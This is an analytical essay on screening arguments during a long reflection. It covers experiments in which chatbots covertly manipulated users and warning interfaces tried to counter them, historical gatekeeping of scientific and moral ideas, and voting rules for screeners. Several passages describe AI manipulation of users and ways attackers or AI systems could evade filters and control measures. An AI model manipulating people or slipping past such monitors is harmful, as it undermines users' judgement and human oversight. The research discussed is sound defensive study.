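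One manipulative reply warmly described a Paris hotel that had worse ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who saw the dismissable warnings, so the group that saw the warnings clearly chose better. For eight of the ten manipulative replies, though, people could only accept or decline a suggestion, and some of those suggestions may have been good. Someone who resisted the chatbot's flattery could therefore have skipped a museum they would have enjoyed.

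The drop from 71.7 to 53.7 percent could mean that people got better at telling manipulation from good advice, or just that they became more suspicious. No group talked to an honest assistant. People also made some choices after ordinary replies, which could have shown whether the warnings put them off good advice too, but the drop was measured only on choices that followed manipulation.

The warnings don't seem to have made people better at spotting manipulation for themselves. Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. Flagging was the main outcome the researchers had planned to measure, and none of the four kinds of protection significantly improved it. People who saw the dismissable warnings were also no more likely than the others to say afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues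 acknowledge that their dog is a second layer of persuasion, and that someone with bad intentions could use such a dog to steer people.

In the group with dismissable warnings, the dog also gave an average of 4.07 warnings per person on the 18 replies meant to be harmless, a false-alarm rate of about 23 percent. On average, it missed 1.27 of the 10 manipulative replies. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.9, close to the value of 2 used for the society's filter. The chatbot didn't always follow its instructions, so a few of the false alarms may have been justified. But when the two lead researchers each judged a sample of 99 supposedly harmless replies, they found manipulation in only 2 percent.

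At that rate, an honest assistant would set off at least one warning in about 83 percent of conversations with seven replies, if the alarms were independent. The detector agreed with the researchers' script 92 percent of the time when they selected it from nine candidates, but only about 80 percent of the time in the experiment. A society that chose its filter by the same kind of trial should expect a similar drop in performance.

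*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a larger experiment that found a stronger effect. In it, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice while the chatbot secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. Without an interface that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives, agreement with that belief rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. With the interface, it rose by 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

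All 488 people talked to a manipulative chatbot, so this experiment also can't show whether DISARM helped people tell manipulative replies from honest ones or just made them more suspicious. It has no false-alarm rate either, because DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation. The chatbot chose a tactic and an incentive before each reply, and DISARM took its explanations from that plan. Nobody outside the experiment would have access to such a plan.

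The researchers had tried to build a detector that worked from the text alone. Two of them and a language model labelled the same 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.35 to 0.49 between the two researchers but 0.01 to 0.11 between the model and either researcher, so the model's labels were almost useless. AI Watchdog's detector did far better, but it was detecting cruder behaviour that the researchers had specified in advance.

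Some evidence suggests that the suspicion spread to AI assistants in general. Trust in them fell in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed what the chatbot was doing. The belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the warnings. This distrust may be reasonable after using a manipulative chatbot, but it would be harmful if most assistants are honest.

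To find out what these warnings do, researchers would need four groups, with honest and manipulative assistants, each with and without warnings. Suppose honest advice normally moves people by 15 points too. If it still moved them by 13 points with warnings, the warnings would be helping people tell honest advice from manipulation. If it moved them by only 3, the warnings would just be making people resist advice in general. The detector would have to work from the text in all four groups, so that honest assistants set off as many false alarms as they would in real life.

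Experiments on language models show why the honest groups matter. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a model only to resist persuasion, it came to reject most correct answers too. They might have missed this if they had tested it only against wrong answers. People differ from language models, and a warning is much weaker than retraining, but neither AI Watchdog nor DISARM rules out a smaller version of the same failure in people.

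### From headlines to moral arguments

The suspicion that these defences create would probably carry over to moral arguments better than any improvement in telling true from false. People can become more suspicious without knowing the right answer. To discriminate better, they need to have learned some feature that separates true claims from false ones, and a feature that works for headlines may not work for philosophy. Emotional language, for example, may be a useful warning sign in a news story, but a pamphlet against slavery would have been full of it. The pamphlet would also have discredited slaveholders and divided the public, so someone who had just played Bad News could find three of the game's six manipulation techniques in it.

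The training methods that look most promising for news are also hard to transfer, because paying people for accuracy or giving them feedback can work only if someone knows the right answers. In another experiment by Leder and colleagues, players who also did exercises with feedback became slightly better at discriminating, while those who only played the game didn't. Nobody could write an answer key for similar exercises on whether promises lapse.

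Disclosing a hidden motive should carry over better, because whether a speaker has one is a question of fact even when the argument is about morality. If Ines's message came from an AI working for a company that builds starships, Tomas would have good reason to be wary of it, like the auditor with the biased list. DISARM suggests that people will use such information when it is accurate. But a company that profits from a conclusion may still have found a sound argument for it, so someone with no stake would have to examine the argument before the society dismissed it.

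The beliefs in these experiments were also easier to change than most moral convictions. In the DISARM study, people chose from topics on which they had started with comparatively little belief and confidence. They talked to the chatbot for seven to ten messages and answered the final questions straight afterwards. Nobody knows whether a warning would still help after years of conversation with a trusted friend, or whether people would have stopped noticing it by then. The effects on Americans in Hoes and colleagues' experiment lasted less than a week, but a society in long reflection would need protection for centuries.

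Researchers could come closer to testing warnings on moral questions, without first agreeing on the answers, by repeating Hewitt and colleagues' comparison between AI conversations and deliberative polls with warnings added to some of the conversations. If the warnings stopped only the shifts in opinion that the polls had not supported, that would be some evidence that they help people tell good arguments from bad ones. If they stopped supported and unsupported shifts equally, they would be protecting people from manipulation but also blocking the changes of mind that good discussion produces.

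## Which new ideas scientific and moral gatekeepers rejected

The experiments on defences against persuasion lasted minutes or weeks, and most used checkable claims. Journal editors, senior scientists and censors have screened new ideas for centuries, and researchers have measured some of what these gatekeepers kept out. How much harm a rejection did depends on whether the idea appeared elsewhere within months, waited decades for recognition, or vanished.

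### Papers that leading medical journals turned down

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62 and rejected 946. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected papers, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). The remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

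On average, the 62 accepted papers were cited more than the 757 that appeared elsewhere. Some of that lead may come from the journals' own fame. But papers that the journals rejected after peer review were also cited more than those that editors had turned down at once, so the screening separated stronger work from weaker. It failed with the 14 most cited papers, all of which the journals had rejected, 12 of them without peer review.

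If the journals had picked 62 of the 819 eventually published papers at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time, so the result doesn't show that editors were biased against the best work. But it does suggest that they had little ability to spot it. If each of the 14 had independently had even a 30 percent chance of acceptance, the journals would have missed them all less than 1 percent of the time.

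Citations are also a poor measure of what these editors were looking for. In *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014), the BMJ's executive editor replied that its research editors choose papers for their likely effect on clinical practice and the breadth of their interest. She added that people tend to lump together two judgements as peer review, the specialists' check on whether the work was done properly and the editors' decision on whether it is important enough for their readers. Editors alone had turned down 12 of the 14 papers, so most of these rejections were probably judgements about importance or fit. A filter for moral arguments could likewise reject sound ones if it also judged whether they were worth people's time.

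Editors often reject papers before peer review. According to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals*, editors at *Science* turn away about 80 percent of submissions at this stage. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that editors tend to reject the weakest papers before review, and that journals were better at picking out highly cited papers before review than after it.

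Four out of five of the 946 rejected papers were eventually published, so for most of them rejection meant delay. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* cites a similar figure, 71.7 percent, for papers that a cancer journal had rejected. Authors can try again because there are many journals and their editors disagree. Even editors of the same journal agree only modestly when they screen the same submissions, as *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* notes, because they have to judge vague qualities such as novelty. This disagreement is unfair to individual authors, but it gives a rejected paper a second review that is closer to independent. If one office had made these decisions for all of medicine, the 14 most cited papers would never have been published.

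### Novel papers and slow recognition

A paper can also be published and then go unread for years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 research articles from 2001 for 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 89 percent of papers contained no new pair. They called the top 1 percent in each field highly novel.

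One highly novel paper came from Peter Klein's laboratory. Doctors had long prescribed valproic acid for epilepsy and bipolar disorder without knowing how it worked. Klein and his colleagues connected research on the drug with research on how cells switch genes on and off, and found the drug's direct target in the cell. Their discovery also suggested a possible treatment for cancer.

Highly novel papers had 57 percent higher odds than comparable papers without new pairs of being among the top 1 percent most cited in their field after 15 years. They also had 15 percent higher odds of ending up in the least cited tenth rather than the middle 80 percent. The absolute advantage at the top is small. If 1 percent of ordinary papers reach the most cited group, about 1.6 percent of highly novel ones do, so an editor who accepted every novel paper would still accept mostly unremarkable work.

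The successes also came late. When Wang and colleagues counted only the first year or two of citations, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They had a clear advantage from the fourth year onwards, while moderately novel papers took nine years to gain one. The extra success came from citations in other fields. Within their own field, highly novel papers were no more likely than others to be among the most cited, even after 15 years.

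Someone who judged papers after two years would therefore conclude that novelty is a bad sign, but would conclude the opposite after 15 years. Journals have a reason to prefer papers that are cited early, because their impact factor, a common measure of prestige, counts citations to papers from the previous two years. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17 percent lower than comparable papers did. The delay also affected novel papers in prestigious journals, so publication in less prestigious ones can't fully explain it.

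The study covers only papers published in journals, so it can't show how many novel papers were never published. Several of its results, including the slow start, did not hold in the arts and humanities, possibly because the citation database covers those fields poorly. The study is therefore weaker evidence about moral philosophy than about medicine.

### Fields that opened after a funeral

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared these scientists' 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading figure had lived.

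After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 percent of all biomedical papers by citations rose by about 38 percent, while those in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its main questions but cited newer research and drew less on the dead scientist's work.

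Few of the 452 scientists had been in a position to block their rivals. In their last five years, only three sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. The growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist and was weaker where close collaborators held influential positions, though these comparisons are less certain.

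Ines made the same kind of choice when she changed the subject instead of triggering Tomas's filter. Many of the missing papers never reached an editor, so a study such as Siler's, which looks at rejected manuscripts, would not include them.

Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about whether science gained overall. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, because they worked less on other subjects, and their papers rarely overturned what researchers in the subfield already believed. A dominant leader may also help a young field settle on shared methods. Earlier tests found little evidence that established scientists accept full scientific revolutions more slowly than novices do. Their study supports Planck's remark for ordinary scientific progress in one group of fields.

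If the pattern is more general, it is a problem for a long reflection whose members live for centuries, because retirement and death now open up fields to new ideas without anyone having to win an argument. An AI adviser that half the population trusts might never retire, and people could hesitate to contradict it even if it never blocked a new idea.

### Books that Italian scholars never wrote

Censorship by the Catholic Church had slower and probably larger effects. Its targets included the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, atomism and the mathematics of infinitely small quantities. The first Roman *Index*, the Church's list of forbidden books, appeared in 1559. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) collected data on scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted each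 scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. From 1470 to 1539, the median published scholar had 93 publications in Italy and 53 in Europe as a whole. From 1680 to 1749, the median was 27 in Italy and 51 in Europe.

Wars, plague and the loss of trade to the Atlantic may also have contributed to Italy's decline. To separate these causes from censorship, the researchers built a model in which authors learn from the previous generation's books and printers choose between orthodox and unorthodox work. When censorship removes some unorthodox books, the next generation has fewer good ones to learn from. Its own unorthodox books are then less competitive, so more printers choose orthodox ones.

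In their simulations, censoring 18 percent of unorthodox books reduced the share of unorthodox authors from 52 to 29 percent. Removing books explains only part of that drop. If censors had removed 18 percent of unorthodox work in each of the three 70-year periods after 1539, and nobody had changed their behaviour, the share would have fallen only to about 37 percent.

Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher. Because the measure is logarithmic, this does not mean 43 percent more publications. Half the effect comes from people moving into safer work. If Italian incomes had stayed level instead of falling by about 20 percent, the same measure would have been only 12 percent higher.

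These figures depend on a model of Italy without the *Index*, which nobody can observe. Counting publications also gives a forbidden astrology book the same weight as a forbidden astronomy book. But the direction of the result is plausible, and other researchers studying printed books and Venetian publishers also found that censorship reduced publication. In the sixteenth century, the censored authors were on average much more widely published than uncensored ones. That gap later shrank, perhaps because the best authors had learned to avoid forbidden subjects.

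A rejected medical paper still exists, and its author can send it to another journal. But if a writer in 1620 chose a safer subject, no archive holds the book they would otherwise have written. Even a society that promised to keep every argument its filter blocked would lose the arguments that people thought too risky to write down.

### Rejected ideas that left no trace

In 1866, Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas. Biologists took little notice until 1900, when others reached similar results and found his paper. People know about Mendel only because his work was rediscovered. Using such stories to show that the truth comes out in the end is therefore survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a selection process only by the cases that came through it.

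Suppose that gatekeepers reject 10,000 ideas, of which 100 are sound, and that later generations revive 20 of the sound ones. Historians who collect famous rejections will find those 20. Their list will contain only mistakes that were later corrected, even though just 1 percent of all the rejections were mistakes and only a fifth of those were corrected. Famous cases therefore make gatekeepers look worse at judging ideas than they were, and make their errors look easier to correct. Admirers of rejected geniuses tend to notice only the errors, while defenders of the system tend to notice only the corrections. Mill distrusted the defenders' reassurance, and called the belief that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood.

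Siler and his colleagues partly avoided this bias by starting with all submitted manuscripts, but they still couldn't judge the quality of the 189 that were missing. The other studies can include only published papers and books.

Mendel's work was also easier to rediscover because peas still behaved as he had described, so anyone could repeat the experiment. A lost moral argument may return if the people it concerned are still suffering and can say so. It is less likely to return if it concerned animals, people not yet born or others who can't speak for themselves.

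### A petition against slavery and a science of breeding

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a petition against slavery. They asked whether any reader would want to be enslaved. They pointed out that Europeans at sea were terrified of being captured by Turks and sold as slaves, yet Christians were doing the same to Africans. They also asked whether enslaved people didn't have as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep them in slavery.

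The local Quaker meeting thought the petition against slavery too weighty to decide and passed it to a higher meeting. The yearly meeting declined to judge it because the question affected so many other things. Philadelphia's Quakers did not ban members from owning slaves until 1776, and the petition was forgotten until 1844.

These Quakers also filtered members' writings through a committee called the Overseers of the Press, which had to approve them. In 1738, Benjamin Lay published a furious book against slave owners without the committee's approval, and the Quakers disowned him. John Woolman wrote a gentler essay, held it back for years, and published it in 1754 with the approval of the committee, which had different members by then. Woolman's essay shows that a filter can eventually let a transformative idea through, though in this case it took a patient author and a mild tone.

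Eugenics met much less resistance. Francis Galton, a respected English scientist, named it in 1883. Its supporters wanted to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from having them. By the 1920s, American colleges were teaching it, and its supporters included scientists, judges and social reformers. In 1927, the United States Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000.

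The effect of a strict filter depends on what it treats as suspicious. Suppose it had looked for distance from accepted opinion, emotional appeals and threats to the economy. The petition would have looked suspicious on all three counts, while a eugenics textbook from 1925, with its tables and distinguished supporters, would have looked respectable. A very strict filter would have blocked both, and a very lenient one would have admitted both. A moderately strict filter would have done worst on these two cases, because it would have blocked the petition and admitted the textbook.

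Adherence to older doctrine might have stopped eugenics. Catholics were among its most organised opponents, and Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. The Church was defending established teaching, as it had when it banned books on the Earth's motion, but this time it was right and many scientists were wrong. Loyalty to established teaching protects people from a bad new idea when the old teaching is better, but it doesn't help them judge whether the old teaching is better.

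Virginia's sterilisation law was poorly tested in court. Buck's own lawyer had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses on her behalf. The case went through several courts without anyone seriously arguing her side.

These two cases can't be used to estimate how often filters get such questions right, since they are famous partly because opinion later changed. But they show that a bad argument can look safer than a good one to educated people at the time. If Williams is right that serious wrongs still go unrecognised, readers today may be setting aside a sound moral argument like the one in the Germantown petition.

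### Whether arguments change a society's morals

The petition's argument was available for 88 years before Philadelphia's Quakers banned slaveholding. The delay may show how much a society can lose by ignoring a good argument. But it might also show that good arguments do little by themselves, in which case blocking them would matter less than was assumed in the earlier calculations.

In *A Better Ape*, Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give arguments a good deal of credit for moral progress. They describe consistency reasoning, in which people notice that they treat two similar cases differently and revise the judgement that is harder to defend. The petition encouraged this kind of reasoning by asking Christians who dreaded slavery under the Turks to compare it with their own conduct. Kumar and Campbell think such reasoning brings progress when people also learn more about the world, for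 instance that women can do well in jobs closed to them. Steven Pinker similarly attributes many moral improvements to better thinking by people in general, as well as by a few great minds.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that nobody has good evidence for this. Kumar and Campbell cite three papers to show that consistency reasoning changes minds. All three concern imaginary cases in which someone can save five people by pushing one person to their death or by flipping a switch that kills one person. In one of these papers, people judged the two actions more alike if they read about pushing first. The order changed ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is much smaller than the change from accepting slavery to condemning it, and other researchers explain the effect without consistency reasoning.

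Small changes might add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people long enough to find out. They also cite a review in which most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection found no significant effect on moral judgement.

Historical evidence has different problems. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 300 learn how brutal slavery is and 300 others come to oppose it in the same decade. Knowledge and opposition both rise, but nobody has reasoned from one to the other. Even if the same people did both, they might have turned against slavery first and then looked for the facts. Or a third cause, such as better schooling or pressure to conform, might explain both changes. Rehren and Blunden find that supporters of the reasoning account haven't ruled out these possibilities, and conclude that we have no idea whether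 moral reasoning directly causes moral progress.

Rehren and Blunden discuss whether reasoning "directly" changes enough individual minds to change a society. They set aside the possibility that it convinces only a few people, whose views then spread through law, prestige or social pressure. If moral change usually happens this way, blocking an argument could do more harm than its small readership suggests. A filter that kept Woolman's essay from a few dozen influential Quakers could have delayed a change that later affected thousands of people who never read it.

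The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson puts more weight on conflict. According to *Echo Chambers and Moral Progress* (Wark 2024), she thinks power makes people arrogant, because they mistake it for moral authority, and ignorant, because nobody can hold them to account for the harm they do. Such people can always find reasons for what suits them. Anderson therefore stresses contention, meaning practices such as argument and protest in which people make claims against others on behalf of someone's interests. In her view, contention works when the powerful have to answer the people making the claims.

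Britain's abolition of slavery fits this account quite well. Many British people thought slavery was wrong long before Parliament ended it, so a lack of arguments can't have been the main obstacle. Abolitionists organised mass petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Enslaved people in Jamaica revolted in large numbers at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

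The revolt came before the Act, but so did the parliamentary reform of 1832, which weakened the slave owners' allies in the House of Commons. We can't tell from the order of events how much each contributed to the Act.

Wark argues that protest or a new way of living may prompt people to reconsider a practice, but that they still need reasoning to see why the alternative is better. He notes that most people have met vegans, but comparatively few have changed their minds about factory farming. He thinks moral reasoning works only between people who really disagree and take one another seriously, because people who reason alone, or with those who agree with them, mostly confirm what they already think. He draws on Mercier, who holds that people produce biased arguments for their own side but judge arguments fairly well when an opponent challenges them.

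This seems the most plausible position, though Rehren and Blunden's doubts also apply to it. Arguments may be needed to turn anger or sympathy into a claim that others can accept, even if they rarely start the process. If so, a filter that removes disagreement does harm both by blocking particular arguments and by leaving people with nobody to correct their reasoning about the rest.

### What an argument filter would miss

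Much of what moved people against slavery was performance, imagery and personal testimony rather than argument in the usual sense. In 1738, Benjamin Lay went to the Quakers' yearly meeting with a hollowed-out book that held a bladder of red juice. He ran a sword through it and splattered the slave owners near him. In 1787, the potter Josiah Wedgwood began producing a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Two years later, Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement.

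A filter for manipulation could have flagged all of these appeals. Lay frightened and shamed his audience, the medallion evoked pity, and Equiano's readers couldn't easily check everything he told them. But like Ines's picture of the old man, the appeals could also show people something they had avoided thinking about.

If a society exempted protest, pictures and personal testimony from its filter, it would also let through some bad ideas, because their defenders use these methods too. American eugenicists, for example, ran "Fitter Families" contests at agricultural fairs, where they gave medals to households they considered good breeding stock. An exemption broad enough for Wedgwood's antislavery medallion would also cover those medals.

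A filter would also have trouble with changes of mind that come from experience. In the pledge example, suppose that after 300 years a few thousand people have grown up in a remote settlement built to test the ships. They like the life and want to leave. They offer no new theory of promises, and when officials send them the old arguments for staying, they go on strike. The filter has no argument to assess, and its record of honest discussion includes nobody who has lived as they have. If it also screens news and appeals, it might well label the strike an attempt to apply pressure. That label would be correct, but the public might never learn why the settlers want to leave.

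## Ways to arrange screening so that sound ideas get through

The Germantown petition went from one Quaker meeting to the next until one declined to judge it, which was enough to stop it. A rejected medical paper can go to another journal and needs only one to accept it. The economists Sah and Stiglitz compared these two arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it. In a polyarchy, the screeners decide separately and one approval is enough.

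### One approval or several

Suppose two screeners each pass 50 percent of sound ideas and 10 percent of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If an idea needs approval from both, 25 percent of sound ideas and 1 percent of bad ones get through. If it needs approval from only one, 75 percent of sound ideas and 19 percent of bad ones get through.

As Sah and Stiglitz point out, the two rules differ only on ideas with mixed reviews. Among the 1,000 arguments about the pledge, 10 of the 20 sound ones and about 176 of the 980 bad ones would get one approval and one rejection. The lenient rule is therefore better if blocking a sound argument does more than 17.6 times as much harm as admitting a bad one. Choosing between the rules is mostly another way of setting the threshold, but the second opinion adds some information. Under the bell-curve model, a single screener lenient enough to pass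 75 percent of sound ideas would also pass about 27 percent of bad ones, while two screeners under the lenient rule would pass 19 percent.

With more screeners, a society can choose a rule between these extremes. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) recommends requiring the smallest number of approvals that makes a project's expected value positive. In the pledge example, each approval multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 5, and each rejection multiplies them by about 0.56. A committee of ten should therefore require three approvals if blocking a sound argument is 49 times as harmful as admitting a bad one, and five if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

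| Rule, with independent mistakes | Sound arguments admitted (of 20) | Bad arguments admitted (of 980) | Harm, if blocking a sound one counts 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 10 | 98 | 588 |
| Both of two | 5 | 10 | 745 |
| Either of two | 15 | 186 | 431 |
| Three of ten | 19 | 69 | 122 |

The committee takes ten times as much work as one screener and, like repeated reviews, works well only if its members' mistakes are independent. If all ten always agree, they pass 50 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of bad ones under any of these rules. The result can be worse if screeners share some mistakes but not others. Suppose two screeners share a prejudice against the same sound ideas but fall for different tricks. Requiring only one approval then admits 19 percent of bad ideas, up from 10 percent with one screener, and still only 50 percent of sound ones.

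AI screeners tend to err together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, where chance would give 33 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent had none. Some of these applicants may have suited the job badly, so the agreement may not all have been error.

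Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. By the standard formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide less evidence than five independent ones. Using another type of AI may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models made many of the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared errors, but a society has no such set for moral questions it hasn't settled.

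If one approval is enough, an attacker can look for the weakest screener. With 20 independent screeners who each pass 10 percent of bad ideas, a bad idea has an 88 percent chance of passing at least one. If every screener must approve, an attacker can keep a sound idea out by corrupting just one of them. Requiring approval from three out of ten screeners makes both attacks harder.

Honest screeners will also adjust their standards to the rule. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, screeners in a polyarchy should be stricter, because nobody checks what they approve and because others have already rejected some of the projects they see. A society that relaxed its rule to one approval might therefore gain fewer sound ideas than the table indicates.

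Transformative ideas would probably gain least. Sah conjectures that screeners are very likely to reject very good but unfamiliar projects, because they have few past cases for comparison and find it hard to explain the projects to one another. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial options, though one of them later accepted it. If each screener passes only 20 percent of transformative ideas, the committee of ten admits about 32 percent of them, compared with 95 percent of ordinary sound ones.

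### Responses short of blocking

A warning leaves the reader free to consider the argument, so a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken block. But some people will believe a manipulative message despite the warning. Attackers could also send many harmless messages that trigger warnings, until people stopped paying attention to them.

Christiano preferred explaining a suspected error to just attaching a label. An explanation takes more work, but the reader can check it and the author can answer it. For example, Tomas might read in his filter's explanation that Ines treats a person with different memories as a stranger, an assumption he needn't accept. Ines could reply that the same assumption explains why nobody should punish a man of ninety for what he did at twenty. They could then discuss the assumption, even if the filter is wrong.

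A society could go further and let a filter block an argument only if it can identify a false statement, a faulty step or a concealed interest. This rule extends Christiano's idea, but he did not propose it. It would protect authors whose arguments are surprising but have none of these faults. It would also let through the attacks Dai feared most, in which an AI imitates an ordinary philosophical conversation and neither the reader nor the filter can find the mistake.

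It may be better to hold some ideas for later review, which leaves a chance to learn more before acting. But delay hurts the people a sound idea would have helped. Anyone who benefits from the current arrangement also has a reason to keep asking for more time, so each delay should have a fixed end. A patient attacker could plan for that by submitting the argument well before it is needed.

The deposits and legal liability that Christiano imagined would mainly reduce false negatives, even if his filter were poor. He compared messages to physical dangers. When he deals with a machine or a building, he wants somebody to be liable for the harm it does, and enough monitoring to make that liability real.

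Suppose the deposit is 100 units, and later investigation catches 30 percent of attacks but wrongly penalises 2 percent of ordinary honest messages. An attack then costs its sender 30 units on average, and an honest message costs 2. But if investigators wrongly penalise 25 percent of transformative ideas, sending one costs 25 units on average, almost as much as an attack. A starship company could gain a fortune by persuading people that Ines is right about promises, but Ines would gain little personally from being right, so a deposit high enough to deter the company would also deter her. A public fund could lend deposits to authors who can't afford them, though attackers would apply to it too.

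It is also unclear who should decide whether a message was harmful. If the message manipulated Tomas, he will be glad he read it and will return the deposit. Christiano's standard is what Tomas would think on reflection, but nobody can observe that, so in practice a court or panel would have to decide. Powerful people could then use lawsuits to ruin authors whose arguments they disliked.

Published lists of measures against superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasion beyond any human's ability, include more direct protections. Only a few designated people could talk to a newly trained AI system. These people would work in pairs, take regular breaks, and have no power to change the system or anyone's access to it. A weaker AI model would rephrase what the system wrote, and in some cases the system could produce only computer code, mathematical proofs or scientific text.

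Rephrasing an argument could remove its charm and carefully chosen wording while keeping its substance, which would help a reader judge it on its merits. But a weaker model doing the rephrasing might leave out the part of a transformative argument that it didn't understand, or mistake Ines's picture of the old man for decoration and cut it. Rephrasing also wouldn't protect against an attacker who had chosen the most persuasive of 300 arguments, because the reader would still get the argument the attacker chose.

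These measures assume that a person whom the AI has persuaded can't persuade others in the same way. That may be reasonable for flattery aimed at one engineer, but it fails for moral arguments, which people pass on because they find them convincing. Two designated readers who came to agree with the AI about promises could persuade the rest of the society without its help.

### Letting some people examine what most ignore

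A society can limit its exposure to dangerous arguments without ignoring them if a minority studies them. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) shows why a community may want some of its members to pursue an idea that everyone considers less promising. In its example, a group of chemists wants to find the structure of a molecule. They all use X-ray crystallography because it gives each of them a better chance than building models by guesswork. But only model building could have found the structure, so they are still looking for it.

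Suppose 100 philosophers want to know why promises bind. With unlimited effort, the usual approach has a 60 percent chance of producing the right answer and Ines's has a 10 percent chance. In one version of Kitcher's model, n people working on an approach achieve a share 1 − e^(−kn) of its full chance, where k measures how quickly it responds to effort. With N people in all, and full chances p₁ and p₂, the best number to put on the more promising approach is

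n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

If k is 0.5, 52 people take the usual approach and 48 take Ines's. The chance of success is then almost 70 percent, compared with 60 percent if everyone takes the usual approach.

Competition for a prize can split the philosophers up without anyone ordering it. If everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning, some will move to Ines's approach because it has fewer competitors. They settle at 86 on the usual approach and 14 on hers, which still gives the community almost a 70 percent chance of success. Kitcher concludes that ambition can sometimes serve a community better than each person's sincere pursuit of the most likely answer. He also notes that one person may not be enough to make progress on a neglected approach, so a whole team may have to move together.

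Kitcher assumes that people will recognise the right answer when someone finds it. This is plausible for a question about a molecule, but the 14 philosophers might develop a theory of promises that the other 86 couldn't evaluate. Dividing the work makes it more likely that someone will develop a neglected idea, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else will accept it.

Kitcher's argument is also strongest when the rival theories are about equally likely to be true. In his model, a community gains 1 unit if everyone pursues the true theory and loses 1 if everyone pursues the false one. If Ines's theory is only 1 percent likely to be true, having everyone ignore it is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and a divided community can hardly do better than that. But if the mistake would be permanent and the loss 100 units, ignoring her theory is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Division is then better, because its worst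 result in the model is 0. Kitcher didn't consider losses of that kind, but a long reflection is meant to avoid them.

This suggests letting a few teams read the arguments that a filter blocks while most people ignore them, though no source proposes this exact arrangement. Fewer sound arguments would be lost, but the readers would be exposed to manipulation, and an attacker would know whom to target. Several teams working separately would be safer than one, because if an attack won over one team, its disagreement with the others would reveal the problem. Sah similarly argues that dividing political authority among more people of the same average ability doesn't change the expected result but makes a disastrous one less likely.

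The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how long such disagreements should last. In his computer models, researchers choose between two treatments, one of which works 50 percent of the time and the other 50.1 percent. They learn only from the treatments that they and their contacts use. If the better treatment has an unlucky run of results and everyone hears about it, they may all abandon that treatment and get no more evidence about it. When each researcher shares results with only two others, some keep using the better treatment longer. With ten researchers, limiting sharing in this way raised the chance that they would eventually agree on the better treatment from 89 to 97 percent.

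The benefit comes from temporary diversity of opinion. Stubborn researchers can also provide this diversity, but if they are poorly connected as well, they may never agree. A society that blocked a moral practice everywhere after a few bad trials would make the same mistake as Zollman's well-connected researchers.

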